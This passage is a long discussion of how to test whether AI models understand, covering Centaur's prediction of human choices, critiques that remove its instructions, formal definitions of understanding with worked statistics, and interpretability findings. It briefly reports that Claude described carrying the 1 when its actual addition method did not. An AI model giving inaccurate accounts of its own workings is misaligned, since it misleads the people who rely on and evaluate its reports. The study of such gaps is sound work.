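Centaur's developers, unlike Claude's, set out to copy human psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe how they made it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They rewrote the 160 psychology experiments as text, including the choices of 60,092 participants, and trained Llama 3.1 further on that text. They trained the model only to predict what people chose, not the wording of the instructions. In terms of the distinction between competence and performance, Centaur learned only from human performance.

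The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the probability it gave to what a participant really did, using the average of

−ln(probability given to the actual choice)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave each of two options a 50% chance would score 0.69. The scores are comparable only within each row of the table, because the experiments offered different numbers of options.

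| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Similar task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about a 64% chance to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialized models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. It also did better on tasks unlike those in its training, though some were less new than others. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, and the training data already included choices among two options and among more than three. Logical reasoning was newer to the model, since the researchers had left it out of the training data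 altogether.

Centaur could also take part in experiments by responding to a record of its own earlier choices. In a game where players choose between two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, its simulated players varied in how they learned, much as people do.

None of this shows that Centaur reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices. In one of its training tasks, participants see letters one at a time and press a key whenever a letter matches the one two places back. People make mistakes partly because they forget. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur receives the full history of a session as text and can retrieve information from it. It can therefore predict that someone will miss a match without having forgotten the earlier letter itself.

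*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought, and the same approach could model data that no human had produced. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy, against 35% for the choices of artificial players. But Centaur had learned from people's choices, and a version that learned from artificial players might well show the opposite pattern.

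A predictor can be useful even if it works differently from the thing it predicts. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of human participants to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions without assuming that its calculations resemble how a protein folds.

A case study in the *Nature* paper illustrates the same point. People chose between two products that four experts of varying reliability had rated. The researchers used Centaur's predictions to develop a simple formula that combined two rules of thumb, and it fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The formula can be written in a few lines, while Centaur has about 70 billion adjustable numbers. At most one of them can work the way people do on that task, and how well they predict choices doesn't show which, if either, does.

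### Taking away the instructions

Critics have tested whether Centaur uses the same information as people, who need to know the instructions in most experiments. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the specialized models did. But it might have worked out the missing information from the rest of the text. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University therefore went further and changed the text in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best.

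- They removed the instructions but left the description of what happened in the experiment.
- They removed everything except the participants' choices, so that Centaur saw only a series of key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or was told to choose J, and on two when it was given only the key presses. The researchers conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns in people's responses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. They add that it made some use of the context, since its predictions were significantly better with the original text, and that their results don't rule out the general approach.

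If a model predicts choices better than a psychological theory does, without any information about what the participants were doing, its success can't be good evidence that it has captured how they thought about the task.

The instruction to choose J is weaker evidence that Centaur misunderstood anything, because the recorded choices came from people who had never received it. A person who read the same text and saw a long series of choices that often weren't J might reasonably decide that the participants were ignoring the instruction, and that she should ignore it too when predicting their next choice. A clearer test would compare Centaur's predictions with the choices of people who had received the new instruction, who would press J if they understood it.

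Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the newer study but received no response before publishing its article. The original paper contains only a partial defence. Centaur's success with magic carpets and logical reasoning suggests it learned more than the quirks of particular experiments, but patterns such as repeating choices could also carry over to a new task. The developers describe turning Centaur into a theory of human cognition as future work.

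### Reliability and representation

How much these discoveries about process should count depends on what understanding means. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, distinguishes understanding as reliability from understanding as representation. On the reliability view, a system understands if others can depend on it to respond correctly, whatever happens inside it. On the representation view, which Moore prefers, a system understands a remark if the remark produces an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. By that standard, someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question.

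Moore accepts that people rarely need to check how someone else represents things. His example is a text conversation in which Alisha writes that she is unhappy and Bowen asks why. She doesn't need to look inside his head, because people assume that others represent things much as they do. That assumption is reasonable about another person but not about a chatbot. Moore also thinks that people can't anticipate a machine's mistakes without access to its representations.

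Moore argues that reliability is necessary for understanding and that representation is sufficient. Both claims can be true only if every system with the right representations is also reliable. One of the taxi models seems to be a counterexample. According to Beckmann and colleagues, it had a good map of Manhattan but lost its place on some long journeys. Moore could answer that understanding requires reliability only under good conditions, as when people excuse the tired bookkeeper. He would then need a way to decide which conditions are good for a machine.

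It is also hard to say how similar a machine's representations must be to a person's. Moore admits that human representations are difficult to measure, and two people who hear the word "dog" may represent quite different dogs. He explicitly limits his discussion to human language understanding, so similarity to people is a natural thing to look for. But a machine that fails his test might still understand in some other way.

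### What a horse could do

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues that studying only a model's answers is the wrong method. He criticizes a report by Microsoft researchers, who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by research on human intelligence and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The researchers in effect assumed that tests good enough for children are also good enough for language models.

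When a child passes a test, or a crow bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle, evolutionary biology and brain studies give observers reason beyond the behaviour itself to expect relevant similarities with an intelligent adult. A language model doesn't share that evolutionary history, and it was trained on a large part of the internet. Grzankowski thinks this removes the support that makes it safe to infer intelligence from behaviour in children and crows, though he doesn't think it rules out intelligence, even of an alien kind.

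His most vivid example is Clever Hans, a horse famous about a century ago for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. When asked for seven times two, he tapped fourteen times. Investigators found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans had an impressive ability to pick up tiny, unintended cues from people, but he wasn't doing arithmetic.

Hans shows that how a system gets its answers matters. He is a weaker example of the need to examine internal processes, because the investigators tested only his behaviour. They tried him with and without blinkers, in front of a crowd and alone, and with questioners who didn't know the answer. A supporter of the human standard could say that these were simply better tests, and that Hans's answers did differ from a mathematician's under them.

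Grzankowski's case is stronger when nobody knows what to vary in a test. The investigators could guess that a horse might be watching faces. With a language model, there are far more possible cues and they are harder to imagine, as the taxi routes and reworded moral scenarios illustrate. Looking inside the model can suggest which questions to ask. Grzankowski also thinks that what researchers find there can count in a model's favour. He bases his view that language models show some real sparks of intelligence on such findings, not on how well the models converse.

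### Comparing processing instead of answers

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright keeps humans as the standard but compares internal processes. He suggests that a machine understands if it processes information in ways functionally comparable to those that matter for understanding in the human brain. He sets aside whether the machine has experiences, a question he thinks may never have an answer.

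Wright argues that language models already have some of the right processing. They represent each word as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. In his example, a map plots animals by deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2), which puts the rattlesnake about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together. Models that also process pictures can connect "apple" with the sight of an apple.

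Wright concludes that this fatally undermines the Chinese room argument, because Searle's man and rulebook contain no map of meanings. This conclusion goes too far, because Searle's rulebook can contain any program, including one with such a map. The man could look up positions and calculate distances without learning that one of the positions stood for a tiger. Wright has shown that the system includes something that behaves like a representation of meaning, but not that Searle must accept it as understanding.

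Wright's proposal is more useful as a research programme. It keeps the first two steps of the human standard, since it still assumes that people understand and doesn't require anyone to define understanding. But its third step requires knowing which features of the brain's processing are critical to understanding, and he admits that much about both brains and models is unknown.

The result also depends on how detailed the comparison is. Claude fails if it has to carry the 1 as people do, but passes if it only has to combine information about size with information about digits. Requiring identical workings would amount to Harnad's T4, while requiring only that a system turn questions into answers would allow a pocket calculator to pass. Wright's word "functionally" rules out the strictest standard, but the proposal doesn't specify which level of detail between these two extremes to use.

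### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf think many researchers stop in the wrong place because of anthropocentric bias. This is the mistake of holding machines to human standards without good reason, and refusing to consider that they might have a real competence that differs from ours. People often warn about the opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, which is attributing human qualities to machines without good reason. Anthropocentric bias comes in two forms.

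The first is auxiliary oversight, the mistake of treating every failure as proof that a machine lacks the ability being tested. Failures can have other causes, as with the glow sticks and jars. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers readily distinguish competence from performance when a model does well, to warn that it might have cheated, but seldom do so when it does badly. Researchers make the distinction in both cases when they study people.

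One example is a dispute about letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? One team found that language models matched or beat the average person on these problems. Another found that the models did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they may find this easier, especially when they can look back at the alphabet. A low score on the scrambled version therefore doesn't show whether a model failed at the analogy or the counting.

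A network can also have a competence that something else inside it obstructs. Researchers trained small networks to do addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. After a network had developed a general method, answers it had memorized earlier still interfered with its results on new sums. Its scores improved later, when training removed those answers. Someone looking only at the scores would have thought it learned to add later than it did.

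The second form is mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist accepts that the machine performs well but assumes that any method different from the human one must be narrow, and that the competence is therefore not genuine. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the method should be judged by how general it is. Their model that adds in its own way is an example, and such a model might even add better than people do.

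They consider the objection that human cognition must be the right standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learned from human text. They treat human abilities as only a starting point, and insist that whether a model has an ability should be an empirical question. If the definition of "adding" included being made of neurons, no experiment could show that a silicon chip adds.

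For this reason they compare methods at the level of the algorithm, the sequence of steps, and ignore the physical material that runs it. Carrying digits in addition, for example, is the same algorithm on paper and on a chip. They expect researchers to revise their ideas of the relevant abilities as they learn how models work, perhaps until the categories no longer resemble the human ones. They also warn against the opposite error of treating a humanlike feature in a network as important when it contributes little to what the network does.

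This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses Claude's addition just because it doesn't carry digits. It has less force against Moore or Grzankowski, since neither assumes that an unfamiliar process must be a bad one. They object that no one can tell from good answers alone what kind of process produced them, and Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers should examine a model's internal processes.

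### A different way of understanding, or none

If a method counts as a competence because it is general, testers need to know how far it extends. Imagine three machines that answer every two-digit sum correctly. The first looks up answers in a table of all 10,000 sums, the second uses only the two paths found in Claude, and the third adds digit by digit and carries. The table has no entries for three-digit numbers, but the third machine can add them the same way it adds two-digit ones. The second machine also does well if its estimates are still off by less than five.

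A tester who knows the process also knows which mistakes to look for. If the two-path machine's estimate is too far off, it should still get the last digit right, so many of its wrong answers should be off by exactly ten. A tester wouldn't expect that pattern from someone who had forgotten part of the one-digit table. This prediction comes from the simplified account of Claude, and a model with other paths might not show the pattern.

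A system may have an ability even if it can use it only over a limited range. Few people can add nine-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it with a pencil, because they know the method and only need somewhere to keep the digits. More time and paper would not help the machine with the table. So it helps to give a system more room to work and see whether it gets further by the same method. The experimental model improved in this way when it chose the right word about the glow sticks after more rounds of calculation.

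Success across a wide range of tasks can still be misleading evidence of understanding. Centaur's predictions extended to new tasks, but the experiments with missing instructions suggest that some of its success had little to do with what the tasks were about. Clever Hans could answer any sum as long as the questioner knew the answer. To count as understanding, a process has to depend on the facts that make the answer right, which for a sum are the numbers being added. Claude's process meets this condition, at least in the journal example. When the researchers replaced the step for 6 + 9 with the step for 9 + 9, the year changed to match the new sum.

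Requiring generality still wouldn't exclude Block's lookup-table machine. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a table of sums can add because it fails on new cases, but nothing is new to Block's machine within the hour of conversation it covers. They could object that the table would run out after the hour, but no conversation of an hour or less would reveal that.

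## Tests of understanding that do not use human answers as the measure

Most problems with the human standard arise because testers leave "understanding" undefined and use people's answers in place of a definition. A tester who defines what it means to understand a subject can grade a machine against that definition instead. She must defend her definition, but she no longer has to decide which people the machine should match or whether it should match their mistakes.

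### Scope, passing grade and ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, offer a definition of this kind. They point out that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism, or Buddhism. So a tester has to begin with a scope, which is a set of questions and the probability that each one comes up. "Arithmetic" is too vague to be a scope, because a teacher expects less of a fifteen-year-old than of a prize-winning mathematician. A scope that includes a question should also include natural rewordings of it.

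Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A person or machine understands the scope if both of these hold:

average score ≥ passing grade

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ ridiculousness limit

Their example of a passing grade is 0.7. The limit on the rate of ridiculous answers should be negligible. To set it, a tester can pick a test length and require a 95% chance that the test-taker gives no ridiculous answers. For 100 questions, this allows roughly one ridiculous answer in 2,000. They don't set the limit at zero, partly because no finite test could establish a rate of zero.

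Ordinary wrong answers only lower the average score. "I don't know" usually lowers it too, but its score depends on the question. It might score 0 for "What is 1 + 1?" and close to 1 for a famous unsolved problem.

In one of their examples, from November 2023, they told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They then asked whether B or C started first. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the information given. ChatGPT answered that C must have started after B because C ended before B, and put the events in the order B, C, A, although it had just written that A started first. When they pointed out that events have duration, it changed the order to A, C, B.

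Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of 2024 understood only very narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries. They supported this with examples like the puzzle, but did not run their own sampling test on a model.

They look only at answers, and defend this with pragmatism, the philosophical tradition in which a concept means no more than its practical consequences. They think we should accept that an agent understands if everything it does fits that claim. On this view, a pocket calculator understands plain division, and Block's lookup-table machine understands any scope that its table covers. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the definition, though the definition is at least clear.

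### A test of long division

Suppose the scope is long division. Nine-tenths of the questions are plain divisions such as 612 ÷ 3, and the rest are word problems, such as how many 48-seat coaches 1,000 people need. A right answer scores 1, a small slip 0.5 and "I don't know" 0.2. An impossible answer, such as one larger than the number being divided, scores 0.

A pupil answers 1,000 questions drawn at random. She gets 830 right, makes 120 slips and says "I don't know" 50 times, so her average is (830 + 60 + 10) / 1,000, or 0.9. To find out how far the tester can trust that figure, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the quantity

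d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

This measures how badly an observed average x fits a true average y. If the tester asked n questions and accepts a risk δ of being wrong, the lowest true average she has to take seriously is the smallest y for which

d(x, y) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

With an average of 0.9, 1,000 questions and a 5% risk, this gives 0.875, which is comfortably above the passing grade.

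The ban on ridiculous answers is much harder to check. The pupil gave none in 1,000 answers, but by the same arithmetic as for 300 matching answers, her true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That is above the limit of about 0.05%, so the test is inconclusive. To pass, she would have to give about 5,800 answers with no ridiculous ones. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions to check the average and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. If it costs $10 to have a person mark each answer, marking 10,000 costs $100,000, and the tester has to start again whenever the developer retrains the model.

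Armstrong uses only one question in *True understanding comes from passing exams*, but his purpose is different, which is to reward an AI for giving a person real understanding of what it has found out. The question is drawn from a set too large to memorize, so the AI does best by teaching her how to work out the answers. The set also includes the opposite of every question, so the AI gains nothing by telling her to always say "no". One answer is poor evidence of how much the person understands, since someone who can answer 70% of the questions will pass 70% of the time, but the AI still has to prepare her for all of them.

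A commenter objected that the AI could give her a compressed table of answers without any understanding. The reply was that a person would have to use the table in her head, and understanding helps people do that. This is a fair reply about people, but it is little help in testing a machine, which can store far more than a person can.

### What an explanation is worth

Teachers don't set 5,800 division sums. They ask pupils to show their working, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain mathematically why this helps. Suppose the pupil describes her method. She works from left to right, finds how many times the divisor goes into what she has so far, writes that down, subtracts, and brings down the next digit. The method covers all the plain sums, which are nine-tenths of the scope. If the tester is satisfied that it never gives a ridiculous result, only the word problems are still in doubt:

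upper limit overall = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (upper limit for word problems)

The limit for the word problems can now be ten times looser, so about 580 answers are enough if none is ridiculous. The number of questions needed falls by less when the explanation covers less of the scope. If it covers half, each remaining question replaces about two of the original ones for checking for ridiculous answers, and up to four for estimating the average.

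An explanation earns this credit only if it is an unambiguous procedure, such as a piece of code, an equation or a lookup table. The tester also has to assume that the agent actually used the procedure and that it would use it reliably on every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that the second assumption is even more optimistic than the first.

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 breaks the first assumption, because Claude said it carried the 1 when it hadn't. A tester who believed the explanation would have credited Claude with being able to do long sums that its actual method might get wrong. If a machine gives its method as code, the tester can avoid this problem by running the code herself. But her result applies to the machine only if the machine runs the same code whenever it divides.

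### Explaining, drawing conclusions and coping with a change

Leyton-Brown and Shoham value explanations because they reduce the number of questions a tester has to ask. Some philosophers think that being able to explain is part of understanding. According to Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a cluster of abilities that together show a mastery of how a fact depends on the reasons for it. On an account like this, someone who understands why 612 ÷ 3 is 204 should be able to explain it, draw conclusions from the explanation, and handle variations of the problem. A tester can set a question for each of these abilities.

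To test the ability to explain, she can ask why 204 has a 0 in it. A good answer is that 3 doesn't go into the single ten, so the result has no tens, and without the 0 the 2 would stand for twenty instead of two hundred.

To test whether a pupil who has worked out that 612 ÷ 3 = 204 can draw conclusions from it, a teacher can ask for 615 ÷ 3 and forbid further long division. A pupil who sees that sharing 3 more gives each person 1 more will say 205.

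As an example of a changed case, suppose sweets come in boxes of 12 packs, and each pack holds 12 sweets. Three children share 6 boxes, 1 pack and 3 loose sweets. A pupil who follows the usual steps by rote will treat this as 613 ÷ 3 and give each child 2 boxes and 4 sweets, with 1 left over. A pupil who knows why the steps work will open the pack, which makes 15 loose sweets, and give each child 2 boxes and 5 sweets.

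None of these questions needs a sample of human answers, because the right answers follow from the arithmetic. But the tester has to ask all of them, since a right answer to one doesn't show that the model can answer the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that in people, the abilities to do something, explain it and spot mistakes in it usually go together, while in a language model separate machinery may support each one. One of their examples is GPT-4o's failed rhyme, where the model's information about rhyme had too little influence on its output.

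They don't conclude that GPT-4o understood nothing about rhyme. A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks the right mechanism, but it can also mean that the mechanism exists and wasn't active, or that another part of the network overrode it. They cite a study of models that were bad at balancing brackets, in which researchers raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying the models' reliable mechanisms.

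### Symbols that go with things

A machine could answer every division question correctly and still be manipulating symbols that have no connection to sweets or coaches. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong treats it as a practical question of how well a system's symbols correspond to the things they are supposed to stand for, and in which circumstances.

One of his examples is the number of people in a room. Someone in the room usually knows the number better than someone outside it, so others should trust her answer while she is there. She could still be wrong in poor light if one of the "people" is a lifelike robot. So the same symbol can be well grounded in some situations and badly grounded in others, and people find out which by checking.

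A machine's internal signal can correlate with one quantity while depending on another. Suppose a signal rises and falls almost perfectly with the number of people in a restaurant all winter, but drops to zero in July while the restaurant is full, because the signal depends on the number of coats. A tester could have discovered this in January by hanging up extra coats and checking whether the signal rose.

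Grounding is connected to extrapolation because a correlation that holds only in familiar conditions doesn't help the machine in new ones. Armstrong used this idea to predict that the GPT models' abilities would level off near the human range. He thought a fairly simple model of how people write would predict text well enough, so training would never push GPT to learn the physics behind what people write about. He suggested giving GPT-3 all the physics papers up to 1904 to see whether it came up with relativity.

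A commenter replied that making discoveries is a different problem from understanding language, and that a model given enough text could understand language as well as people do and still be bad at discovery. Another defended the link between understanding and discovery by comparing such a model to a student who has memorized the formulas of calculus but can't derive them.

GPT-6 Astra's results on research-level problems are evidence against a ceiling near human ability, at least in mathematics. They don't show that the reasoning about grounding was wrong, because developers now train models to do more than predict text, and this may supply the push that Armstrong thought was missing.

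### Three tiers inside a language model

Researchers can also check the connection between symbols and things by looking inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, an idea they find in many philosophers. They distinguish three tiers of understanding. In the first, a model connects the different appearances of one thing. In the second, it connects things into facts, and in the third, it connects facts under a principle.

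They call the lowest tier conceptual understanding, and their main example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in any of several languages or in a picture. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. It also affected what the model did. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what its physical form was, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

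The middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, includes fixed facts, such as the link between Michael Jordan and basketball, and situations that change. The evidence that models can understand changing situations comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to make legal Othello moves from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules.

Researchers trained probes, small separate programs designed to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The best early probes identified each square as black, white or empty with error rates as low as 1.7%. Another team found that much simpler probes worked almost perfectly if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When the researchers changed a disc in the model's internal record, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

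This is stronger evidence than correlation, because it shows that the model used its record of the board. It is harder to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' finding that Othello models often got the board wrong when trained to describe it. Perhaps a model can use its record to choose moves but fail to use it for a new task. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on its record in the last few moves of a game, when cruder rules may be enough.

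Principled understanding is the highest level. The example is again clock-face addition, this time on a circle with 113 positions, so 55 + 71 makes 13. A small network first memorized the sums it was trained on. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get nearly all new sums right.

When researchers took the network apart, they found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles. In effect, it gave each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of

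cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is how many times the numbers go round the circle. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, the answer next to it scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. With k = 20 the neighbour scores only 0.44, but some answers further away come close to 1. The network added up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer did well on all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz regard this as a change from rote learning to a grasp of the principle. The network did only this kind of sum, so this result alone is weak evidence about chatbots. Their later paper adds a case from Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, which uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for months. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and a later step turns 14 into February.

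They don't claim that language models usually work this way. In the same model, good methods exist alongside memorized text and crude shortcuts, and the shortcuts can determine the answer. Researchers found a mechanism that correctly detected whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms, which responded to whether the statements were plausible, sometimes overrode it.

For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann's later definition requires more than sound machinery. Under this definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case activates sound machinery in the right way and that machinery controls the answer. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the machinery is, from its "hold", which is how reliably the machinery controls what the model says.

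### Where people come back in

People write all of these tests, but that doesn't make human performance the standard. The answer key to a division test would be the same even if everybody got the answers wrong. Human performance becomes the standard only when a tester has to consult it to decide what counts as a pass.

The human standard returns in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition with the word "ridiculous". Their framework takes the scope and the scores as given, so someone else has to decide whether, for example, "20 remainder 40" is a ridiculous answer to the question about the coaches. It is correct as arithmetic but leaves forty people without seats. Leaving the 0 out of the answer to 612 ÷ 3 gives 24, which is wildly wrong, but a teacher may forgive it because she knows that pupils often make this slip. Leyton-Brown and Shoham similarly allow rare ridiculous answers, partly because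 we still credit other people with understanding after an occasional lapse.

Some ability accounts explicitly use human performance as a measure. The article *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* contrasts understanding with learning by heart and requires flexibility with new tasks. It also requires a system to perform linguistic functions "at or near human parity", so a tester would need a human baseline. Accounts that require explanations have a less obvious version of the same problem, because a tester has to decide whether an explanation need only be true or must also make sense to people. If the network with 113 positions could describe the cosines it uses to add, the description would be accurate, but many teachers of addition wouldn't accept it.

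In Armstrong's account, an observer judges a system's symbols by comparing them with her own. If a machine tracked something people had no concept of, no human observer could call its symbol well grounded, however useful the symbol was to the machine.

Beckmann and Queloz face a similar limit. Researchers recognize a feature when it matches something they already have a word for, and the two admit that not all features will. This limits what researchers can find more than what can pass the test, so it is a milder problem, though it could easily introduce anthropocentric bias. Beckmann and Queloz also use humans as the standard when they explain why models don't deserve the trust we give each other. They say that humans look for a few simple principles that explain a great deal, and that models don't. But many people understand long division without ever having looked for such principles.

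### The pupil and the program

Suppose a pupil called Ruth gets only 60 in 100 plain division sums right, but she can explain every step and usually finds her mistake when told there is one. A program gets every plain sum right, but it prints only the answers, whatever anyone asks it. The scope is limited to plain sums.

| Account | Ruth | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Leyton-Brown and Shoham | Depends on the marking, probably no | Yes |
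| Abilities | Yes, if her slips are excusable | No, since it can't explain |
| Grounding | Yes for her idea of sharing, less so for her written answers | Yes, within its range |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Unknown without evidence of her internal processes | Depends on how it divides |

If each of Ruth's 40 wrong answers earns half marks, her average is 0.8, which is above the passing grade. But suppose she left out a 0 in ten of them, and the tester calls those ten ridiculous. Her average is still 0.75, but she fails because she gives ridiculous answers about 200 times as often as the limit allows. Her explanations don't make up for this, because an explanation earns credit only if the agent applies it reliably, and she doesn't.

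A philosopher who holds an ability account can treat her as people treat the tired bookkeeper, but needs some evidence that her slips come from carelessness. Her success in finding them is good initial evidence. The program fails because it can't explain, although a philosopher who cared less about explaining might give it partial credit for the conclusions it can draw.

The program's numbers match the world better than Ruth's do. Its remainder is a more reliable guide to how many sweets will be left over, even though the program has never had any contact with sweets. On the practical account of grounding, this counts in the program's favour. People who think grounding requires handling the objects will disagree.

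On Beckmann and Queloz's account, whether the program has a principled understanding of division depends on how it works inside. It has none if it looks up stored answers, but it may have some if it carries out a general procedure. Its failure to explain its answers doesn't count against this, because they treat doing and explaining as separate abilities. Their account is about language models, but in its terms Ruth might have a deep understanding with a weak hold.

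The program cannot explain its answers, but its owner could easily connect it to a language model that recites the textbook explanation of long division whenever anyone asks. The pair would then always be right and always have an explanation, even if the explanation had no influence on the calculation. A tester could check for that influence by giving them the 6 boxes, 1 pack and 3 loose sweets to share among three children. If they recited the reason for every step and then divided 613 by 3, she would know that the explanation had played no part in producing the answer.
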